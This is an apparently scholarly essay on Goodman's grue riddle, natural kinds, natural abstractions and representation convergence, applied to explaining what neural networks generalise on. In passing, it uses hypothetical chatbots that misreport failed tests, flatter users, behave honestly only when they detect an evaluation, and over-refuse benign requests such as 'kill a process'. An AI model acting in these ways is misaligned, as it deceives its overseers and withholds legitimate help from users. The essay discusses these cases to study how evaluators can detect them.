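Grue fails this test in a space with one axis for colour and one for time. Blue is at 0 and green at 1 on the colour axis, and dates before t are at 0 and dates after t at 1 on the time axis. An early green object (1, 0) and a late blue one (0, 1) are both grue, and the point halfway between them is (½, ½). An early blue object (0, 0) and a late green one (1, 1) are both bleen, and they have the same midpoint. No point can be both grue and bleen, so the two regions can't both be convex. Green and blue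 can both be convex, because a straight line at ½ on the colour axis separates them.

This result depends on the choice of axes. If the first axis runs from bleen to grue instead of from blue to green, grue can be convex and green splits into two separate regions. Gärdenfors ties the axes to human perception and to scientific theories, so his test is useful to people who already have good reasons for describing things in a particular space.

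Scorzato argues that convexity is both too strict and too lenient as a general rule. Science relies on things that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and for these the choice of axes is arbitrary. People can also use convex properties to build an implausible theory out of a crude rule and a long list of exceptions. Scorzato therefore requires convexity only of direct measurements. A thermometer can show 20 ± 1 degrees, but no single direct reading is "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose a gemmologist with an imprecise clock first examines a green emerald very close to time t. The measurement is a single range in colour and time, but translating it into grue and bleen splits it in two, because the stone is grue if t has not yet passed and bleen if it has. Scorzato argues that a device for measuring grue directly would have to be less precise or detect some new quantity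 besides colour and time.

The same restriction helps with simplicity, because a rule's length depends on which features the language treats as basic. Preferring features that allow a short rule seems sensible, and one way to make this exact is to give each hypothesis a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. If "all emeralds are green" takes 20 bits and the grue version takes 50, the prior odds are 2^30, or about a billion to one, in favour of green. In a language that has "grue" as a basic word, the lengths are swapped, and the same formula gives odds of about a billion to one in favour of grue.

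Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, has this problem too, because it depends on the programming language. A theorem shows that an output's complexity in two languages can differ by at most roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But that program can easily be longer than 30 bits, so the theorem doesn't settle the choice between green and grue. Taking the shortest formulation across all languages doesn't help either, because the symbol Ξ makes every theory equally short.

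Scorzato's measure is the length of the shortest formulation that is logically equivalent to the theory and lets people measure the same things with the same precision. He illustrates the measurement condition with a joke German conspiracy theory that the city of Bielefeld does not exist. The theory has to qualify the ordinary assumption that people rarely lie, making an exception for anyone who claims to have lived in Bielefeld. A believer can hide the exception by calling everyone else "Ξ-people" and assuming that Ξ-people rarely lie, which is as short as the ordinary assumption. But to use the new term throughout science, researchers would have to ask every survey participant whether they had lived in Bielefeld.

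So a feature that shortens a rule may still be a bad choice if recording it takes information that nobody collects. Scorzato defends this standard by how well it matches the theories scientists accept, and regards any demand for a guarantee of future success as a return to Hume's problem of induction. An analyst who picks the simplest features by this standard follows good scientific practice, but has no guarantee that the next prediction will be right.

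### How people collect the cases

Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that the problem lies in how people get their evidence rather than in predicates such as "grue". On his account, people can project any predicate unless they know that the observed cases have it only because of something that sets them apart, such as having been observed. Someone who has seen only cooked lobsters shouldn't expect live ones to be red, because the ones they saw would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. The emeralds examined before t would still have been green if nobody had examined them by then, but they would not have been grue, so people shouldn't project "grue" from them.

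Jackson's condition suggests a useful routine in which the analyst lists everything the collected cases have in common and asks, for each item, whether the cases would still have the feature without it. Dorst objects that answering this requires the kind of knowledge that is in dispute. People know that examining an emerald doesn't affect its colour because they have projected "green" successfully in the past. Somebody who grew up with "grue" might judge that the emeralds would have stayed grue even if nobody had examined them.

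Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, accept that a condition like Jackson's may be necessary but show that it isn't sufficient. Suppose a gemmologist weighs a thousand emeralds, using a scale so precise that it would give a different reading for every stone in the world. Every stone in the collection then fits the predicate "has one of these thousand weights or is blue". Each would still have fitted it if nobody had collected the stone, because its weight would have been the same. But projecting this predicate to all other emeralds implies that they are blue. A model that had memorised its training examples and behaved differently everywhere else would fit a description like this.

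Thorn and Schurz start from the conditions under which sampling works. The sample has to be random, and choosing an object must not change what it is like in itself. They simulated a population of 10,000 objects, randomly assigned some of them a property G, and drew random samples of 100. In the worst case, when half the population had G, the share of objects with G in the sample differed from the share in the population by just under 0.04 on average. They then tested a grue-like property, which an object has if it is in the sample and has G, or is outside the sample and lacks G. When every object has G, the whole sample has this property but only 1 per cent of the population does, an error of 0.99.

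The objects with G had nothing in common except a random mark, and sampling still worked. Thorn and Schurz therefore allow a wide range of features. They accept "born in France", which refers to a particular place, and even membership of an arbitrary list of objects, provided that the list doesn't depend on which objects end up in the sample. To exclude predicates like the one about weights, they rule out projecting a predicate when the evidence for it rests on something that people know to be more common in the sample than outside it. Their argument also assumes that being green is a property of an object in itself and that being grue isn't. They take this from common sense and science, and don't claim to answer someone who doubts both.

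Even if an arbitrary list of properties will do, Thorn and Schurz find that natural ones have an advantage when samples are small. They simulated populations of a million objects, each with four measurements between 0 and 1. The objects were scattered around eight random prototypes that stood for natural kinds. Thorn and Schurz then used samples to estimate how common various categories were. One set of categories divided the range of the first measurement into eight equal intervals, and the other consisted of eight clusters of similar objects that an algorithm found in the sample. The clusters gave slightly more accurate estimates in small samples, but this advantage disappeared as the samples grew.

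This is modest support for natural properties. The algorithm fitted the clusters to each sample while the slices stayed the same, so the difference may not be due to naturalness alone. The simulation also measured only how common each category was, whereas people mostly want natural kinds so that they can infer some of an object's properties from others.

### What people should project and what a model projects

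All these accounts concern what people should expect of the world. Someone who wants to predict a model needs to know instead which predicates the model projects, meaning which ones its outputs follow on new cases. A slightly extended example from Thorn and Schurz shows how much the two can differ. An agent, Tamara, examines emeralds with a sensor that reports only whether an object is grue, and it reports "grue" for every stone. She then learns that the date is t and works out that all the stones so far were green. Thorn and Schurz argue that she should expect the remaining emeralds to be green too.

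Suppose a colleague wants to predict what the sensor will report. If Tamara is right, the next emerald will be green. A green emerald that nobody examined before t is not grue, so the sensor will report "not grue" for the first time. The colleague therefore has to use "grue" to predict the sensor's reports, even though Tamara is right to project "green" about emeralds.

A network may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the photos. A zoologist choosing features to identify wolves would include ears and leave out snow, because ears are a better guide to whether an animal is a wolf. But if the network relies on snow, anyone using the zoologist's list will mispredict its behaviour, and learning more about wolves won't improve the list.

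A model is also part of the world, so people who predict its behaviour face Goodman's riddle again. "The sensor responds to green" and "the sensor responds to grue" are rival hypotheses about a device, and both fit every report it gave before t. The philosophers' advice also applies to this choice, but to devices rather than emeralds. Someone who knows how engineers build sensors may have good reason to expect this one to detect green, but they would be wrong. People can also get kinds of evidence about a model that they can't get about emeralds, by studying its training data, looking inside it and constructing new inputs.

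*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds*, a short text from 1987, suggests that successful AI has to evade Quine's problem of deciding which similarities matter, rather than solve it. People who train neural networks can evade it because gradient descent finds a rule without anyone making that decision in advance. But the trained network still treats some inputs as alike and others as different. Anyone who wants to predict its outputs has to find out which, so they can't evade the problem in the same way.

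### Applying the accounts to a trained network

A language model's training text is the nearest thing it has to a record of use. The analogy with entrenchment is fairly close, because training strengthens whatever helps to predict that text. People wrote most of the text, and they use "green" constantly but "grue" almost only in philosophy, which is some reason to expect the model to project human predicates. But other regularities also help to predict text, such as the typical layout of a web forum or the way one group of writers places commas. Features that track these regularities can become entrenched during training even if no language has a name for them.

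Because entrenchment belongs to classes rather than words, a model's fluent use of the word "harmful" also doesn't show which messages it will refuse. Its past refusals fit many different classes, just as past uses of "green" fit both green and grue. Kripke's addition example applies to real networks in the same way. If a network has trained only on sums of numbers below 57, we can't assume that it will answer 125 when given 68 plus 57. An analyst can test that sum, but each test shows only how the network answers the sum tested.

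Quine's argument that learning needs some prior sense of similarity applies to neural networks, because a network that treated all new inputs as equally unlike its training examples could not generalise. His reassurance about evolution doesn't extend to them, because a network's standard of similarity comes from its architecture, initial weights, data and training procedure, and was not selected for helping ancestors find food. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has applied Quine's ideas to neural networks in more detail. Goodman's objection also applies to networks. If training favours one of two rules that fit the examples equally well, the reason must lie in how the network learns.

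Lewis's natural properties are a standard for describing the world, and gradient descent does not directly favour them. A property with an absurdly long definition in physics is as good as any other if it lowers the error on the training examples. Lewis also used naturalness to interpret people. He held that, other things being equal, "plus" means addition rather than quaddition because addition is more natural. People make a similar assumption when they say a model responds to threats rather than to some strange mixture of threats and punctuation, but with a model they should treat it as a hypothesis to test.

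Gärdenfors's proposal requires a choice of space. Photographs of wolves don't form a convex region in the space of pixel values, because averaging the pixels of two photographs produces a blur with two faint animals in it. They may form one in the space of a network's activations. A probe that classifies an input as positive when w·h + b is above zero selects everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is always a convex region. Fitting a probe is therefore close to testing whether a concept is natural, in Gärdenfors's sense, in the model's own space. This test is too easy to pass unless the analyst holds back some examples to check the probe on, because with 4,096 activations and 2,000 examples, some flat boundary will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

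Simplicity also has to be measured relative to the network. A single unit with colour and time as its inputs can output "green", but it can't compute "grue", which is an exclusive-or and needs at least one more layer. If the inputs are grue and time instead, a single unit can output "grue", but computing "green" takes the extra layer. A rule's simplicity therefore depends on how engineers encode the inputs and arrange the units, and a rule that takes a paragraph to state in English may be easy for a network to learn.

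Boyd's account matters most for words that describe traits of models. Suppose a chatbot has lied about its own actions, flattered its users and reported that a failed test had passed. Someone may call it deceptive and predict that it will also hide its mistakes from an auditor. On Boyd's account, "deceptive" names a kind of model behaviour only if some mechanism makes these behaviours occur together. Seeing some of them is then evidence for the rest. But if each behaviour has a separate cause, the word is more like "jade", and the prediction about the auditor has little support.

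In people, such behaviours may go together because of lasting motives, upbringing or concern for reputation. A language model may have learned the same pattern from the text people write, or it may have learned each behaviour from a different part of its training. Evidence that the behaviours go together in people therefore doesn't show that they do in a model. A researcher can check by changing one behaviour, through training or by altering the model's activations, and seeing whether the others change too. Boyd allows for exceptions, so a few honest answers from a chatbot would not show that "deceptive" is the wrong word for it.

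Jackson's condition is often easier to check for a model than for an emerald. Suppose a chatbot answers honestly throughout a safety evaluation. The evaluators need to know whether it would have answered honestly outside an evaluation. They can test this by removing the signs of an evaluation from the input and asking again, because the model can respond only to its input. They still have to guess what those signs are. If the honest answers depend on those signs, the evaluation also breaks the second of Thorn and Schurz's conditions, because choosing a conversation for the sample changes what happens in it.

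Thorn and Schurz also discuss a case very close to predicting a network. A device takes a number from 0 to 1,000,000 and outputs 0 or 1. A function f matches the device's output on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs. Another function f* agrees with f on those inputs and gives the opposite output for the other 999,001. Thorn and Schurz conclude that people can't project either function to the remaining inputs from the sample alone.

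This seems too strict if the analyst wrote f down before drawing the sample. If f were wrong about 1 per cent of all the inputs, the chance of it being right about all 1,000 in the sample would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Nobody could have written down f* in advance, because its definition depends on which inputs were drawn. An analyst who fixes the features and the surrogate before testing them on a random sample can therefore be fairly confident about the remaining inputs from the same range.

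That confidence doesn't extend to inputs outside the range, or to a function the analyst chose after seeing the sample. In these cases, Thorn and Schurz's conclusion still applies, and the analyst needs another reason to expect the device to compute one function rather than another. If the device has output 1 for every even number so far and 0 for every odd one, most people will expect this to continue, because they know what kinds of devices people build. For a neural network, the corresponding knowledge is which functions training tends to produce.

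## Whether trained models come to share human concepts

Before testing whether a chatbot refuses threats, an analyst has to judge how likely it is that training gave the chatbot something like the human concept of a threat. If training usually produces human concepts, the analyst can start looking for an explanation with a short list of familiar words. If it usually doesn't, the analyst has little reason to trust an explanation in those words, even one that fits a thousand refusals.

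### Summaries that the world favours

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, expects trained models to share many human concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world makes some summaries much more useful than others, so a wide variety of minds and machines will come to use the same ones. An abstraction of a thing keeps the information that helps to predict other things far away from it, and drops the rest. A gear in a clock has too many atoms to track, but noise wipes out almost all the detail about them before it can affect the hands, leaving the angle through which the gear has turned. Tracking that angle therefore helps a person or a network predict the hands with little computation. There was no similar reason to expect a network to track Lewis's natural properties, because they had no connection to what gradient descent rewards.

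Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one observer's concepts translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on how probable every combination of observations is. Each of them explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. Bob may use any latent that accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Alice can be certain that his latent determines hers, whichever one he picks, exactly when her latent Λ meets two conditions. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ:

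P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy requires each part alone to be enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. Temperature is roughly a natural latent for two separate portions of gas in the same container. Measuring either portion gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion carry almost no further information about those in the other.

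Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so it is something they share, and Bob's latent therefore determines it. The converse also holds because Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each part alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. After she sees one batch, her average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the more frequent side to within about 0.12 bits.

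The theorem has three gaps for someone who wants to predict a network's behaviour. First, it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree about the observations, whereas a person who projects "green" and one who projects "grue" disagree about every unexamined emerald. Second, it guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's. If Bob memorises X₁, his memory determines the temperature of the gas, but he may never use the temperature. Third, the translation from his latent to hers can be arbitrarily complicated.

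Natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell use gases, dice and similar systems as examples. They leave people to find out which words refer to natural latents, and nobody has shown that "threat" does.

### Senses, memory and goals

The online essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form a concept of blue, however long it watches the same scene as a system with a colour camera.

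The essay's main example is a game on a grid of six by six pixels. A program moves a cursor and can flip any pixel between black and white. It scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, the program can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, without using the concept "top half". If training penalises long programs, it will probably use that concept, because two rules are shorter than 36. But if the score instead rewards a white rim and a black centre, an equally short program will divide the grid into rim and centre, even though the world, the program's view of it and the memory limit are unchanged.

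Wentworth replied in the comments that narrow or weak systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, while highly general ones need nearly all of them. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He accepted that the hypothesis would be false if general, capable systems with different goals or constraints failed to converge on the same abstractions.

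Wentworth's reply helps more with large language models than with small classifiers. A network trained only to separate huskies from wolves is like the pixel program, because its training rewards a single distinction, which it may be able to make from snow alone. A language model has to predict text on almost every subject, so the concepts people write with are more useful for its task. Even so, the reply is about which concepts a system has available, and an analyst needs to know which one determines a particular output.

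### Comparing one network with another

If the world favours certain concepts, networks trained on different data should come to resemble each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, by converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

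Researchers can't compare two networks neuron by neuron, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons. They compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Take n photographs with captions. For photograph i, list the k other photographs whose activations in an image model are closest to its own. For caption i, do the same with the captions in a language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

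score = average over i of (number of items on both lists ÷ k)

If k is 10 and the two lists for a photograph share three items, that photograph contributes 0.3. Unrelated networks score k ÷ (n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 when k is 10 and n is 1,024 pairs.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models using 1,024 photographs and captions from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher on similarity to image models, and the highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of large differences between the models.

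Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size alone can raise similarity scores. Under several common measures, two unrelated networks look more alike the more activations they have per input. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deep networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of photographs and captions many times, recomputed the best match each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced.

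Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of models. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for a measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

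You, Jang and colleagues (2026) showed in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, they joined all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This score ranked 204 pairs of networks almost exactly as the neighbour score did (a rank correlation of 0.968). They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 20 per cent difference cut a link's weight to about a sixth, the neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. The drop alone proves little, because any stricter rule lowers a score. It matters more that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the rule became stricter.

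Whether networks converge therefore depends on which differences count. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that measures at either extreme are useless. A measure that ignores every reversible linear transformation can't distinguish between any two networks with at least as many activations as test inputs, while one that requires identical distances would classify almost every pair as different.

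### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence against relying on convergence. It measured how far an image model and a language model agree on an item's ten nearest neighbours, and changed only the number of photographs in the collection. When the collection grew from 1,024 photographs to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as their collections grew. Ten neighbours among 1,024 photographs are the nearest 1 per cent, and two models may choose the same ones because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, an image model may match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one that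 names the same make.

When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood along with the collection, keeping it at 1 per cent of the total, the score between image and language models held steady. The models agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. This also changes what Gröger and colleagues' result means, because the "local" agreement that survived their correction was also measured over the nearest 1 per cent.

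To test whether the captions leave out too much, Koepke and colleagues used descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement between language and image models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the similarities among the inputs, it levelled off at 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between image models. When they repeated the original comparison with newer language models, the rising trend did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it partly continued on two older tests of language prediction and common sense.

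Some of the disagreement does come from the captions, because two people who describe the same scene mention different things. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separated this noise from the comparison by using several captions for each scene:

observed similarity = corrected similarity × reliability of the image side × reliability of the text side

With 5,000 video clips, Kutlu used only two captions per clip to predict the similarity that averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions would give, with an average error of at most 0.004. The correction also changed the ranking of models. With single captions, a model with 22 million parameters appeared more similar to the image model than every language model with 7 billion parameters did. After the correction, it fell behind the Pythia family of language models on the video clips. A ranking of models by how well they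 match the world may therefore partly reflect how consistently they handle differences in wording.

Evidence from other kinds of models is also mixed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among networks that predict how a visual scene will change, with limits that depend on their architecture.

### Similar networks and human meanings

All of these scores compare one network with another, and two networks can agree perfectly while both differ from people. Two classifiers trained on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow might both label a husky in snow as a wolf, and their agreement would come from the photographs. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect broad agreement anyway, because models train on overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often try to build systems that perform as people do.

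Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose something inside an animal or a network becomes active for dogs, and also for horses in poor light. The pattern of activity fits two interpretations, that it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. Fodor's puzzle is related to Goodman's, and finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't solve it. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the activity and how that contributes to success or failure at a task.

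In one comparison with people, Huh and colleagues followed earlier work and found that language models arrange colour words in roughly the way human vision arranges the colours, even when the models learned only from text. This supports the expectation that a model will treat green as people do. It is weaker evidence about rarer concepts or unusual cases, because people write about colour all the time and the comparison used ordinary colours.

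### Whether success would be a miracle

A philosophical argument supports a similar conclusion without comparing any networks. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, a network's accurate predictions on cases absent from its training data would be an enormous coincidence if its internal features matched nothing real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold the related view that models generalise to the extent that they learn the real-world structure reflected in their training data.

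Bas van Fraassen replied to Putnam that successful theories survive because scientists discard the others. Gradient descent likewise discards whatever fails to predict the training examples, so success on those examples needs no further explanation. Putnam's argument still has some force for success on new examples, which does need explaining, but it shows only that the network has found a regularity that also holds in those cases. Such regularities include the snow behind wolves in photos and the patterns behind adversarial examples, which people can't see.

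Larry Laudan argued that false theories have often predicted well. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel's theory of light correctly implied that a round disc would have a bright spot in the middle of its shadow. The theory described light as waves in an ether, which doesn't exist. Physicists kept his equations after abandoning the ether, his central concept. So even excellent predictions from a network are weak evidence that it contains the particular concept an analyst has in mind.

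Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, which would fill part of this gap. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that research into the mechanisms of networks can't succeed unless it is true. Their argument is a reason to test the principle, but it doesn't show that the principle is true. The principle also leaves open whether people can understand those algorithms using existing words or would need to coin new ones.

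### What human text teaches

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is a more direct reason for them to share human categories. A model will better predict what somebody writes after "he threatened" if it can tell what people count as a threat.

*Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for human categories in ELMo and BERT, two early language models. The researchers used a probe to group the models' activations without human labels, then compared the groups with human categories. The probe found a group for people in ELMo and a group for dates in BERT, and it separated small numbers from large ones in both. Because the categories weren't chosen in advance, this is better evidence that the models represent them than a successful probe for a preselected category would be. But the method misses a lot, so failing to find a category is only weak evidence that a model lacks it.

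This argument probably applies to some kinds of concept more than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, expects AI systems to have deeply alien concepts in the places that matter. In the post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives this a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that he would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of an electron in an AI system. He expects less overlap for concepts to do with action, and least for those that depend on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand", because a machine may have nothing that corresponds to effort. Another commenter replied that a system that predicts people well needs to represent what they want, even if it wants nothing similar itself.

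Neither side offers an experiment, but the disagreement matters for trait words. "Considerate" and "clear" depend on what people find painful or difficult, so an analyst has less reason to expect a model to share these concepts than to share "electron" or "wolf". The reply is stronger for language models than for most other networks, because so much of the text they are trained on is about what people want.

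Whether a model shares human concepts may also depend on its ability. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has suggested that models become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder again as they pass it. A weak model lacks the capacity for human concepts, and a very strong one may find better ones. Training a model to predict human text draws it towards human categories. Later training often rewards correct solutions to mathematics or coding problems, whatever concepts the model used to reach them. A model can also be far better than people in one subject and worse in another, so sharing human concepts in everyday conversation is little evidence that it shares them in mathematics.

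A model can have a perfect copy of a human concept without that concept controlling its behaviour. Yudkowsky raised the separate worry that developers may be unable to direct training at a concept even if the model has it. Wentworth agreed that ordinary training won't do so reliably. Suppose a chatbot can define a threat and correctly tell threats from other messages when asked. Refusal training may still have taught it to refuse in response to violent vocabulary. It would then refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a process, but help someone word a polite threat to a witness.

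### The same boundaries on unusual cases

Similarity scores can't rule this out, because they measure how a network arranges inputs, not where its behaviour changes. Suppose two networks arrange ten photographs in the same order, from an obvious husky to an obvious wolf, with the same spacing. They get a perfect score on every measure of similarity. But one network may switch from "husky" to "wolf" after the fifth photograph and the other after the seventh, so that they label the sixth and seventh differently.

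Convergence on human concepts would support the explanation "refuses threats" only if the chatbot refused exactly the messages that people would call threats. A mismatch on a rare kind of message barely lowers the explanation's fidelity until that kind becomes common, and the chatbot's own refusals can make it common. For example, a chatbot might refuse every direct threat but no veiled ones. If users reword refused messages as veiled threats, the share of veiled threats will grow and the explanation will fail more often, even though the chatbot has not changed.

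When people are evenly split on whether an unusual message is a threat, there is no human boundary for the chatbot to match. The informative cases are unusual messages that people classify easily. For example, people can tell that a threat quoted in a court report doesn't threaten anyone, and that a compliment on how pretty somebody's children look walking home alone is a threat.

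## Finding the features a model generalises on

If a chatbot refuses to summarise a court report that quotes a threat, its refusals don't follow the human concept of a threat. Researchers can find out what a network follows instead by training networks on data in which rival features predict different labels, by reading and editing a network's activations, or by retraining a model on small new datasets and seeing how it extrapolates.

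### Patterns that people can't see

A faint change to a photograph can make an image classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. In an example from 2014, a network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence after researchers added a pattern too weak for people to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. As Cameron Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, many of them surprised researchers by also fooling networks they were not made for, even into giving the same wrong label.

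Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. In their explanation, an adversarial change alters these patterns. Networks trained separately on similar photographs learn similar patterns, so the same change can fool all of them.

To make this exact, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the label y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let E stand for an average over photographs. Then

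usefulness = E[y · f(x)]

usefulness under attack = E[lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ]

A useful feature is robust if its usefulness stays above zero under attack, and non-robust if it doesn't. Suppose ear shape has a usefulness of 0.6, and changes too faint to see can reduce this only to 0.5. A fine texture might have a usefulness of 0.9, which the same changes could reduce to −0.3. Ordinary training rewards usefulness regardless of robustness, so it will tend to give the texture more weight, even though people would explain the classifier by the ears.

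Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by building training sets in which only non-robust features predicted the label. They started with a normally trained network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a new class and adjusted the pixels, too slightly for people to notice, until the network assigned the photograph to that class. They then replaced the correct label with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

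In one version they chose each target at random, so what people could see in a picture was unrelated to its label. In another they gave each class a fixed target, so every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". They repeated both versions on larger photographs from the ImageNet collection, grouped into nine broad classes. The new networks correctly labelled the following shares of ordinary photographs.

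| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 per cent on the nine-class set. With random targets, some of the accuracy may come from visible features, because the alterations can add a faintly visible trace of the target class. Fixed targets rule this out, because the visible features then point to the wrong class.

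The fixed targets also reproduce Goodman's problem in a real network. Two rules fit every altered picture in the training set. One gives the label "cat" to anything that looks like a dog, and the other gives it to anything with the hidden cat pattern. The rules disagree on ordinary photographs of dogs, which don't have the cat pattern. A network that went by appearance would get every ordinary photograph wrong. The CIFAR-10 network got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have used the hidden patterns in many cases. A surrogate based on the visible contents of the training pictures would have had perfect fidelity on those pictures but would have wrongly predicted the network's labels for ordinary ones.

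Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the result on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measuring 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones.

Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of training set. They began with a robust network, trained to give the correct label even for adversarial examples. For each photograph, they took an unrelated picture and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's last layers as the photograph did. The new picture therefore contained the features the robust network used and little else that predicted the label. Networks trained on these pictures in the ordinary way were accurate and much harder to fool than usual.

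"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that no explanation of a normally trained classifier can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network while the network relies on non-robust features. Hiding those features from the explanation makes it less faithful. Developers who want an explanation in human terms have to change how they train the network, and this reduces its accuracy. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the network trained on adversarial examples labelled 87.8 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 94.1 per cent for the normal one.

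### Real features and artefacts

Quine thought evolution gave people some reason to trust their sense of similarity. Buckner points out that features outside that sense may still be useful for prediction. Non-robust features appear to be projectible, since they predict labels on new photographs, not only on the training set. But they aren't natural in Quine's sense, because people can't perceive them as similarities. Buckner asks whether scientists should also rely on such features if networks can use them to predict how proteins fold.

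Buckner's answer depends on where the features come from. Researchers had mostly argued about whether adversarial examples come from signal or noise, and he adds artefacts as another possibility. An artefact is a by-product of how a camera, a network or a brain processes its input, but it can still be an excellent predictor. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is and how bright it is, although there was no bright ring in the scene. While living in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras only when he cycled through a particular forest where sunlight flickered between the trees, so the auras perfectly predicted that he was in the forest even though they were not part of it.

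Predictive success therefore can't distinguish real features from artefacts, and neither can human perception. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them might fail to understand the birds' mating displays.

Buckner therefore argues that researchers need a theory of artefacts for neural networks, and suggests how to start one. Researchers could classify the features and trace each kind to the design choices that produce it, as they have already traced a checkerboard pattern in generated images to the spacing of one operation in the network. They could also check whether the same feature appears in networks with very different designs, or intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes. For example, migraine medicine can remove a visual disturbance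 from someone's view of a forest without changing the forest. Whether a feature counts as an artefact would still depend on the purpose, since lens flares belong in a film if the director added them deliberately.

An artefact that a classifier responds to matters as much as a real feature for predicting the classifier's output. The distinction becomes important when conditions change. If a feature comes from the camera lens, predictions based on it may fail when someone replaces the camera, even if the animals are the same.

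People also have some insight into what these networks respond to. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people adversarial images, many of which looked like nonsense, and asked which label a computer would give each one. For most of the images, people chose the computer's label more often than chance. But they were choosing from a short list of labels, which is much easier than working out what feature the network had used.

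### How general the hidden features are

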